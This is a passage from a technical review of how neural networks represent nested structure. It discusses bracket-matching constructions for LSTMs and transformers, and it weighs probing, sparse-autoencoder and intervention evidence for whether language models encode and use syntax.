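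For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, the formula gives 3 · 3 · 17 − 3 = 150 units. A construction with a separate unit for every possible stack would need about 10¹⁵ units, because there are 100,000³ stacks of height 3 alone.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the sizes given by their formula on strings with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million tokens of training, the LSTMs in every configuration had an error below 0.01% on closing brackets in strings longer than any in training. With many types and greater depth, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the LSTMs can't simply have memorised each one.

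These experiments measured only behaviour, but the counting argument lets us infer something about the networks' internal states. A recurrent network that closes every bracket correctly must be in a different state for every stack, so its state contains the full stack in some form, though not necessarily in the separate slots used in the construction. Suzgun and colleagues' failure on Dyck-2 looks less fundamental, since their networks had only four units and 10,000 training strings. Hewitt and colleagues' formula gives ten units for two bracket types and a depth of only 5.

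### Hahn's limit on transformers

A transformer doesn't have to store everything in one state, but Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer of fixed size still can't handle Dyck languages perfectly at unlimited length. The result has two versions, one for each of two kinds of attention.

With hard attention, each head puts all its weight on a single position. Hahn shows that a small share of the input symbols can be fixed so that the heads attend mostly to them, leaving the output dependent on only a bounded number of the other symbols, however long the string is. For brackets, he sets the first fifth of the string to openers and the last fifth to closers. The middle still determines whether the whole string is balanced, but the transformer's output depends on very little of it. Hard-attention transformers therefore fail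 even on Dyck-1, which a single counter can recognize.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. Hahn proves that in such models, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. For example, two strings might have the same long run of `()()()` after different openers, one round and one square. The next closer must match the opener, but the two final vectors become nearly identical as the run gets longer. If the prediction depends smoothly on that vector, the model gives both closers about the same probability, which is no better than guessing. The difficulty comes from the length of the strings rather than their depth, since they are only two levels deep.

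Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer handles all shorter strings perfectly, but the number of layers and heads or the size of the weights has to grow with that maximum. The proof for soft attention also assumes that no step in the network can magnify small differences without limit. Layer normalisation, a standard component, can do this because it rescales every vector, however small, to a fixed size. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used it to bring the prediction error arbitrarily close to zero on two other languages from this debate, including the language of strings with an odd number of 1s.

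### Matching brackets with two layers

Yao and colleagues also rely on layer normalisation in their two-layer transformer, which predicts the possible next brackets in strings with k bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of D. The first layer computes the depth, and the second uses it to find the bracket that must be closed next.

In the first layer, a head gives every position up to the current one the same weight. Each opener has a value of +1 and each closer has a value of −1. At position i, the head therefore returns d/i, where d is the depth.

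This average can't serve as a depth signal by itself. It is exactly 1 after each of the first three brackets of `([{}])`, although the depth is 1, then 2, then 3. To get rid of the division, the feed-forward part of the layer forms two numbers:

(d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i)

It needs 1/i for this, which another head or the position encoding can supply. Both numbers contain the factor 1/i, so their ratio depends only on the depth. Layer normalisation then removes this factor by rescaling the pair to length 1. The full construction also includes the negatives of both numbers, so that the mean is zero and subtracting it during normalisation changes nothing.

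For `([{}])` with D = 3, this gives:

| Position | Bracket | Average d/i | Depth | Depth code | Latest opener at this depth | Closer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1/1 | 1 | (0.24, 0.97) | ( at 1 | ) |
| 2 | [ | 2/2 | 2 | (0.55, 0.83) | [ at 2 | ] |
| 3 | { | 3/3 | 3 | (0.83, 0.55) | { at 3 | } |
| 4 | } | 2/4 | 2 | (0.55, 0.83) | [ at 2 | ] |
| 5 | ] | 1/5 | 1 | (0.24, 0.97) | ( at 1 | ) |
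| 6 | ) | 0/6 | 0 | (0, 1) | none | none |

After the fourth bracket, the average is 2/4, so the pair is (2/4, 3/4). After the second, it was (2/2, 3/2). The two pairs point in the same direction, so scaling each to length 1 gives (0.55, 0.83) for both.

A head in the second layer then compares the current position i with every position j up to and including i. Writing u for the depth code, and o for a number that is 1 at openers and 0 at closers, the score is

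20D² (u_i · u_j) + 2o_j + j/n

where n is the length of the string. The product of two codes is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller otherwise. The large factor in front makes a difference in depth outweigh everything else. The second term favours openers, and the last favours later positions. From position 4, the candidates score as follows:

| Position j | Product of codes | Score |
|---|---|---|
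| 1, ( | 0.94 | 171.7 |
| 2, [ | 1 | 182.3 |
| 3, { | 0.92 | 168.7 |
| 4, } | 1 | 180.7 |

The head selects the `[` at position 2 and copies its type, which the feed-forward part uses to predict a square closer. The preference for later positions matters in strings such as `()[`, where both openers have depth 1 but only the square one is still open. When nothing is open, as after position 6, a start token at the front of the string, omitted from this example, represents the empty stack.

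This network contains a counter but never builds a stack. The opening brackets stay at their positions in the input, and at each step the network looks up only the innermost one still open. The vector at the fourth bracket holds the depth and the type of the [, but not the type of the ( that encloses it. A recurrent network has to store the type of the ( as well, because it can't look back at earlier input. Correct closing therefore shows only that a transformer can find the innermost open bracket.

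Matching brackets correctly doesn't prove that a model has a counter. Yao and colleagues give another construction, with D + 1 layers, that recognises the same languages without computing depth. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours on both sides, and matching pairs cancel out. In `([{}])`, the curly pair cancels first, then the square pair, then the round one. Matching brackets requires some record of which brackets are open, but it does not require a depth count.

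The two-layer design uses less memory per token than a recurrent network because it stores one bracket type at each position instead of m of them in one state. But its numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the string length, if only to tell the positions apart.

### What trained transformers contain

A construction shows what a transformer's weights could do, but training may find a different solution. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings with eight bracket types nested up to ten deep. Models with two or more layers closed brackets with near-perfect accuracy on strings of the lengths they had trained on, up to 700. On strings of up to 1,400, only models that encoded position as a single steadily rising number stayed that accurate. The usual position encodings failed, so an apparent limit on nesting can be partly a problem with representing position.

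*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) provides evidence of the lookup itself, reporting that trained models attend to the correct earlier bracket and that the start token can mark an empty stack. Yao and colleagues point out that their second layer does the same lookup. They attribute the less regular pattern at greater depths to the depth code, which is hard to learn for unlimited depth. The attention weights are consistent with a transformer that finds the top of the stack, but they don't show what information the model uses to find it.

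Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, looked for the depth signal in transformers with one layer and four heads. They trained the models on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 to predict every symbol that could come next. They then trained probes, one per bracket type, to classify the depth at each token from the layer's output. The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks, and were trained on 8,000 samples and validated on 2,000.

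Even the linear probes were highly accurate. As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on randomised depths, and accuracy fell to around chance, so the probes weren't just memorising. The researchers also built a transformer for Dyck-1 using Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into transformer weights. The same kind of probe succeeded on it, which confirms that the method finds depth in a network that represents it.

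Neither check shows how well the probe could recover depth from an untrained network. Attention with random weights is often close to uniform, and uniform attention over openers and closers produces something like the average in Yao and colleagues' first layer. Some of the depth signal may therefore come from the architecture rather than training.

Probe accuracy was higher for the Shuffle languages than for Dyck-1, and rose with the number of bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because the depth of each type changes less often when a string contains six types. Individual depths probably also stay lower, leaving the probe fewer values to choose from. In either case, the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model counts better.

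Tiwari and colleagues describe their finding as stack-like, but it shows counters, because each stack contains only one kind of symbol and is fully described by its height. They state that they make no causal claim, which would require an intervention such as deleting the depth signal.

### Grammars that are harder than brackets

A closing bracket can be paired immediately if it matches the opening bracket on top of the stack. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars whose structure a reader can't determine so early. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below, for up to seven levels, and the hardest grammars produce strings of only the digits 1, 2 and 3. The strings can be 729 digits long, and the same short sequence of digits can belong to different phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on only the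 strings, not the grammar.

The textbook way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which keeps a table of which phrases each stretch of the string can form and uses the entries for short stretches to fill in those for longer ones. Suppose the grammar has a rule that a phrase of type a consists of a b followed by a c. If positions 1 to 4 form a b and positions 5 to 9 form a c, then positions 1 to 9 form an a.

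Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict, for every token, the type of phrase that contains it at each level. The results for their hardest grammar, in percent, were:

| Level of phrase | Original GPT-2 design | With rotary positions | With fixed uniform attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Next level up | 97.6 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
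| Next | 94.3 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| Next | 88.4 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| Largest phrases below the whole string | 85.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

(Rotary positions are a newer way of encoding a token's position.) Trained models score well above the untrained one at every level, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why the probe can recover phrase types. This probe is more powerful than one that reads a single vector, because it can combine vectors from the whole string. But at the end of a phrase, the vectors at that token and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the phrase accurately.

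To find out how the models do this, Allen-Zhu and Li measured attention between pairs of tokens and subtracted the average for pairs at the same distance. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring phrases. Dynamic programming needs this link to combine phrases. In the example above, the information about the b is stored around position 4 and the information about the c around position 9, so position 9 has to attend to position 4 for the model to combine them into the a. They conclude that the models use something like dynamic programming.

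The results for the fixed-attention model make this less certain. In that model, each head always takes a plain average over a window of earlier tokens, so it can't learn to attend to phrase ends. Yet probes recover phrase types from it about as well as from the other models, and it completed strings better than the original GPT-2 design. The probe results are therefore no evidence for attention between phrase ends, and the attention pattern has to be judged without them. The pattern also matches dynamic programming only loosely, because dynamic programming can be implemented in exponentially many ways and Allen-Zhu and Li don't identify a specific one.

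*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's work as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, a dynamic-programming method that computes how probable each phrase is. It adds that such studies leave open how the models learn the algorithm and how much data this takes. Allen-Zhu and Li found a record of completed phrases, not a depth counter or a stack of open brackets.

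### Searching for features without choosing them first

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of active features, and researchers then check what those features respond to. For *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained many sparse autoencoders on the first-layer output of two-layer transformers. Each transformer had learned Dyck-2, a small fragment of English, or a language of arithmetic expressions called Expr, and over 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid.

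In the Dyck-2 model, one feature activated only above a certain depth (for example, above 11 when the mean depth was 8.3). Other features linked an opening bracket to its closing bracket, mostly at lower depths. Their values fell into a few narrow ranges, and the value at the opening bracket determined the value at the matching closing bracket. Menon and colleagues interpret this as some form of counter, which seems fair. The features carry information about depth, but they don't encode an ordered list of bracket types.

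These features are probably only part of what the model needs. When Menon and colleagues replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the Dyck-2 model produced valid strings only about half the time, averaged over the sizes and sparsity levels of the better designs. The Expr model did so more than 99% of the time. Whether the features were interpretable also depended heavily on the training method. Autoencoders that allowed a fixed number of active features usually gave interpretable ones, while those with the more common penalty on total activity did not.

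Expr also provides a test of whether a counting feature affects a model's output. Its expressions put the operator first, so a model has to track how many more expressions are needed. Menon and colleagues found a feature that was active when exactly one more was needed, and fixed it at its highest value, at zero and at the negative of its highest value. In the four examples they give, the model still produced exactly the number required (4, 1, 2 and 8). Fixing a feature for adjectives in the English model also had essentially no effect.

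A poor autoencoder probably doesn't explain the null result for Expr, since the reconstructions preserved nearly all of the model's performance. But a feature that responds only to the value 1 could be a by-product of a count that the model stores elsewhere. If so, changing the feature would not change the count. Menon and colleagues then added a training term that rewards features for affecting the output. This produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the English model's output as predicted, but no such features for Dyck-2 or Expr. They suspect that the new term favours features used by the feed-forward layers, whereas counting and bracket matching depend on attention.

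## The view that readable structure may play no part in the computation

Sceptics accept that probes can find syntax trees and nesting depths in a model's activations, but they argue that this does not show the model uses them in its computation. For example, changing Menon and colleagues' counting feature did not make the model miscount.

The arguments for this view don't depend on one another, and some of them rule out much more than others.

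### A probe can learn the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score well because the activations contain the structure or because the probe has memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure the memorising with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. For parts of speech, the labels might look like this:

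| Word | Sentence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | The keys rust | noun | adverb |
| rust | The keys rust | verb | noun |
| rust | The rust spreads | noun | noun |

"Rust" has the same control label in every sentence, even though its real label depends on the sentence. The researchers drew the control labels at random, so the language model can't have learned them. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

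Hewitt and Liang tested this on vectors from ELMo's first layer. They also made a control task for finding each word's head. For each distinct word, they chose at random whether every occurrence would attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
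| Part of speech | Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Finding the head | One matrix that scores pairs of words | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network probe also learned nearly 93% of the arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. When predicting syntactic heads, the network probe did slightly better on the random rules than on real syntax.

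Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identities, which are easier to read there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, so it is odd to penalise a probe for memorising well. They also point out that a control task is not much like language because it removes all ambiguity, so the best possible probe for it would be a lookup table with no learned parameters.

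*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's control score is due to the probe alone. A probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the random labels but replaces accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose a sender has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels using a probe that predicts them. A label takes one bit to send if the probe gave it a probability of 1/2, and five bits if the probe gave it 1/32.

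In one version, a sender transmits the labels in increasingly large blocks, and both sender and receiver retrain the probe after each block. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits to send. Random labels keep needing many bits for longer, because the probe has to learn each word's label separately.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels. The number of bits needed to transmit the labels differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. A second version of this measure, which also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On ELMo's word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real ones still took fewer bits.

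A powerful probe's accuracy means little without a control. This objection applies less to the structural probe, which has only one matrix and did much better on trained networks than on an untrained one.

The control also has to test for the particular shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations will work when patched into another run. Whether a patch works depends partly on position, so one of its controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control. A probe for nesting depth needs a similar check because position limits how deep the nesting can be (the depth can't be 5 at the third bracket, for example).

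### The activations hold no more information than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues have a more radical objection, which applies even to a perfect probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a linguistic label T and a model's vectors R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the vectors are known.

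The model computes R from the sentence S, so R can't contain more information about the label than S does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, then S can in principle be recovered from R, and nothing has been lost either. Therefore

I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different vectors. On this definition, asking how much syntax BERT contains is the same as asking how much the sentence contains. The definition also doesn't distinguish a probe that finds the structure from one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train.

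They then compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the type of a dependency link was 4.48 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit and BERT's to 0.45. BERT's advantage was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total, the largest gain in any of the 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. Some of the estimated gains were negative because the probes had limited training data, although in theory the gain cannot be below zero.

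These small gains are weaker evidence against syntax trees than they seem. For dependency types, the probe received both the word and its head and only had to classify the link between them. Finding the head depends much more on context, and Hewitt and Manning's probe did far better at it with BERT's vectors than with context-independent word vectors.

The main reply is that information can be present without being usable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. If the definition of information takes the reader's limits into account, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead limits the data available to the reader.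 Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommended that future work define ease of extraction more precisely.

Attention heads in a transformer's later layers read the residual stream through linear maps, so a head could use depth fairly directly if it is linearly decodable, but not if only a large neural network can extract it. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, regardless of their accuracy. The information argument therefore rules out the bare claim that a model "contains" syntax, but not the claim that training makes syntax easier to decode. Even if syntax is easy to decode, later layers may not use it.

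### Correct bracket matching doesn't fix the mechanism

A model that closes every bracket correctly needs some record of which brackets are open. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that little else about how the model works follows from its accuracy. The paper calls a method myopic if it examines one part of a model at a time, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix.

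They study two-layer transformers on bounded Dyck languages, assuming that the first layer's output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth, as it can in Yao and colleagues' construction. They then ask what the second layer must do to predict perfectly on strings of any length.

Let e(x) be the first layer's vector for bracket x, and let W_K and W_Q be the matrices that produce keys and queries in the second layer. For every opener a with its matching closer b, and for any two closers x and y that leave something open, the model must satisfy

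(e(a) − e(b))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(x) − e(y)) = 0.

The gap between the attention scores of a and b is therefore the same whether the model attends from x or from y. The two brackets then always receive attention in the same ratio, so suitable value vectors can make their contributions cancel out. Correct prediction requires this cancellation because a pair that has already closed has no effect on what can come next.

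The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. Let v be the attention layer's sum for the original string and u what each inserted pair adds to it. After β pairs, layer normalisation gives

(v + βu) / |v + βu|.

If u is not zero, this approaches u/|u| as β grows, and the information in v disappears. Two strings with different brackets still open would then get the same prediction. To avoid this, every matched pair must cancel completely. For models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, Wen and colleagues prove a looser version of this condition, in which the allowed imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

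Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a completely uniform one. If every position gets the same weight, all the gaps between scores are zero. To see how such a model can still match brackets, give each combination of type and depth its own perpendicular direction. An opener adds one unit along its direction, and the matching closer subtracts it. For the string `([{}`, the contributions are:

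| Bracket | Depth afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | + round at level 1 |
| [ | 2 | + square at level 2 |
| { | 3 | + curly at level 3 |
| } | 2 | − curly at level 3 |

The curly brackets cancel, leaving a round bracket open at level 1 and a square bracket open at level 2. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward part of the layer can compute that the next closing bracket must be square.

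This model's attention pattern shows nothing about nesting, but the sum encodes every open bracket and its level, which is everything a stack would contain. The result is therefore a strong argument against inferring the mechanism from attention patterns, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks a stack.

Training also produces a wide range of attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. The researchers compared training runs by adding up the squared differences between their attention weights on one test string. Over 40 random starting points, this total averaged 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When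 they fixed the first layer so that each combination of type and depth had its own vector, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore seems to depend on what the first layer learns.

These models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned a fully general rule. This leaves room for a reply from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translate a small trained transformer into a program in RASP, a family of programming languages for describing what transformers compute, then delete the parts of the program that have little effect on its predictions. They accept the simplified program if its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs.

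For models that also work on longer inputs than they trained on, this often produced a short, readable program, including one that counts brackets in bounded Dyck languages. It failed for models that don't generalise to longer inputs. Some of the disorder that Wen and colleagues found may therefore come from models that had not learned a general solution. But their theorem also covers models that are perfect at every length, and even these can have different attention patterns.

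Wen and colleagues also argue against judging a model by a single weight matrix. If a transformer with random weights is four times as deep as any given transformer and somewhat wider, then with high probability some of its weights can be set to zero so that it closely approximates the smaller one. Half of the larger model's layers then perform the computation, while the other half, which can be anywhere in the network, only pass their input along.

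With high probability, the large random model can be pruned to approximate either of two transformers that do quite different things, while one matrix chosen in advance ends up the same in both cases. A researcher therefore can't tell from that matrix alone which of the two functions the network computes. The proof covers only pruned random networks, though, and ordinary training may not produce such cases. It also doesn't apply to methods that trace how several components work together, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work on such circuits.

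### A simplified model can agree on familiar strings and fail on new ones

Researchers often simplify a model before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

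They trained two-layer transformers on 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The second layer attended mostly to the last open bracket, and the models' internals resembled Yao and colleagues' construction. Wen and colleagues seldom saw this pattern. One possible reason is that a language with more bracket types and deeper nesting leaves fewer workable solutions, but neither study tested this.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in two main ways. The first reduced its keys and queries to a few dimensions, chosen from 1,000 training strings. The second put all the attention on the highest-scoring position, which requires no data. They compared the results on closing brackets at least ten positions from their openers:

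| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Four dimensions | All attention on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns, new types | 100% | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| New patterns, familiar depths | Nearly 100% | Often a different prediction | Close match |
| Deeper than in training | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

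The low-dimensional version makes the original look worse at generalising than it is. Even with eight dimensions, it failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This helps to find the matching bracket but doesn't distinguish depth 3 from depth 5, and the simplified model's attention tends to fall an even number of positions away from the right place. By contrast, putting all the attention on one position makes the model look better at deep nesting than it is.

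The researchers repeated the first test on four-layer models trained on Java functions with brackets up to three deep. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other features of real code also indicate which bracket comes next. But it fell on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the function. When the researchers simplified it to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original model's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

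Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but they note that a feature can be important for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variation. Their results show that an explanation can't be trusted just because it reproduces the model's behaviour on familiar strings, but they don't show that depth is irrelevant. The simplified model seems to have lost precise information about depth, so the results fit rather well with the view that the original model uses it.

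### Why the test is to change the activations

To find out whether a model uses its depth signal, researchers have to change that signal and see whether the model's predictions change. Better probes can't show use, because a probe's score doesn't involve the model's predictions. Correct predictions aren't enough either, since very different mechanisms can produce them. Even a simplified model that matches the original's predictions may stop matching them on new inputs.

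Probing and patching can give different results for the same vectors. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a component is unused. Patching is also limited, because it can show that a vector affects the answer without showing what information the vector carries.

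*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in four language models. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the same directions often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to examine a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2. Only about 12% of the features that best matched the probe were also among the most important to the model. Removing these shared features changed the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe did pick up some features the model uses, but its weights didn't show which ones.

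In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), Sharma and colleagues ran this kind of test on brackets, where they could check the effect of each intervention against the right answer. They also started with a linear probe for depth, then removed the direction it found while the model was running.

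## Do syntactic probes read syntax, or word order and vocabulary?

Deleting the direction that a probe reads is informative only if the probe reads syntax. This is hard to verify in ordinary English, because words linked in the syntax tree are usually close together and often related in meaning. A probe could connect "dogs" to "bark" because "dogs" is the subject of "bark", because the words are adjacent, or because barking is something dogs do. Control tasks can't separate these explanations, because the model's vectors contain real information about closeness and meaning.

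### Sentences made of invented words

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, yet English speakers can tell that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep". In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) similarly tested probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem.

The test sentences came from the English Web Treebank, with invented words in place of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had to match the original's detailed part of speech, so an invented plural noun replaced a plural noun. For example, "The keys to the cabinet rust" could become "The blenks to the frobe sprill". There were 1,361 invented words, and where none matched, the real word stayed. Word order and function words like "the" and "to" also stayed the same, so the correct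 tree did not change.

The probes were trained on normal sentences. If they read only syntax, they should do just as well on the nonsense sentences. The researchers tested this with the structural probe and the perceptron probe, which only has to get the links right, not all the distances. They ran both on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

Every combination did worse. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but on BERT the probe still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors plus positions by 20.4 points.

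The structural probe was scored by the correlation between true and predicted distances, and compared with a baseline that ignores the words. For a 12-word sentence, for example, this baseline returns the tree whose links are most common in 12-word training sentences. BERT's lead over the baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

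A baseline with no access to the words does so well because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some are far more common than others. With directions and the treebank's 36 labels, there are over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that nobody should cite these probes as evidence about syntax, because they partly rely on meaning. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, since a probe that learned to use meaning during training may miss syntactic information that is still there. They didn't have enough invented words to train the probe on nonsense sentences too, which a fair test of the model would require.

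I would add a technical reason to distrust the GPT-2 result in particular.

A model's tokeniser is likely to split an invented word into pieces, and the researchers used only the vector at the first piece. The ending that marks a plural or a past tense often sits in a later piece. In BERT and RoBERTa, the vector at the first piece can still include information about that ending, but in GPT-2 it can't, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Some of GPT-2's drop may therefore reflect how the researchers chose the vectors rather than a reliance on meaning.

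### Long links and deep links

In their 2025 study of the probes' errors, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word predictability made little difference to whether the probes recovered a syntactic link. They tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and checked whether the reconstructed tree contained each true link. They measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word.

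They take this as a sign that the probes should do better on nonsense than on long or deep links. The Jabberwocky results are consistent with this, but they show that the probes still do worse on nonsense than on ordinary sentences. The model has to infer an invented word's meaning and part of speech from its form and context, whereas even an unexpected real word has a meaning and part of speech that are already familiar.

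Linear distance mattered much more. In sentences like "The cat quickly and silently walks", adverbs separate the subject from the verb, and there is no other noun to confuse the probe. A linear distance of three words still cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Depth in the tree also hurt. In ordinary text, when the head of a link was ten levels down, the trained probes did about as well as the raw activations with no probe at all. But deep links and long links overlap, and the researchers used constructed sentences to pull them apart. One type puts clauses in the middle of other clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves":

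| Subject and verb | Linear distance | Depth of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| mouse – moves | 9 | 0 |
| cat – chases | 5 | 2 |
| fox – protects | 1 | 4 |

The probes did better on the inner subject-verb pairs, despite their depth, because the words are closer together. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is right next to its verb, accuracy fell with depth but rose again at the end of the sentence. So depth affects accuracy separately from distance, though the effect of distance can be larger.

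The probes do poorly even on the sentence type that started this line of research. Given a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet rust", the Polar Probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and wrong parses outnumber correct ones. Results are somewhat better for BERT-large, where each word's representation can draw on the whole sentence.

The probe's errors are more common when both nouns have the same number, as in "The keys to the cabinets rust", even though the verb is easier for a model to predict in these sentences because either noun would give the right form. They are presumably harder for the probe because "cabinets" could be the subject of "rust", while the singular "cabinet" could not.

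Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for why probes become less accurate as the distance between linked words grows. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe. The model may also encode syntax in a non-linear way that a linear map distorts, or it may not encode all of it. One of their results suggests that the probe is at least part of the problem, because the Polar Probe's accuracy falls more slowly with distance than the structural probe's, even though both read the same vectors.

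Word distance doesn't fully explain the probes' results, though. Both probes recover links far more accurately than a baseline that uses only word positions. Distance also can't explain why Chen and Chin found "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". That effect held for all 20 of their embedded verbs in 11 of the 13 models, and for at least 18 in the other two, so it doesn't depend on a few familiar word pairs.

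### Some relations are much easier to read than others

A UUAS of 80% could mean that the probe recovers every kind of link fairly well, or that it recovers the easy kinds almost perfectly and misses most of the others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each grammatical relation separately in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. Their measure, UASL, is the share of a relation's true links that appear in the probe's tree. Because the structural probe never sees the relation labels, UASL measures how readable each relation is, not how well the probe can name it.

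They did this for 42 relations in newspaper text, using BERT-base, two newer models of the same general kind (DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT), GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. BERT-base had the highest overall UUAS, at 81.5%, about three points above the much larger GPT-J.

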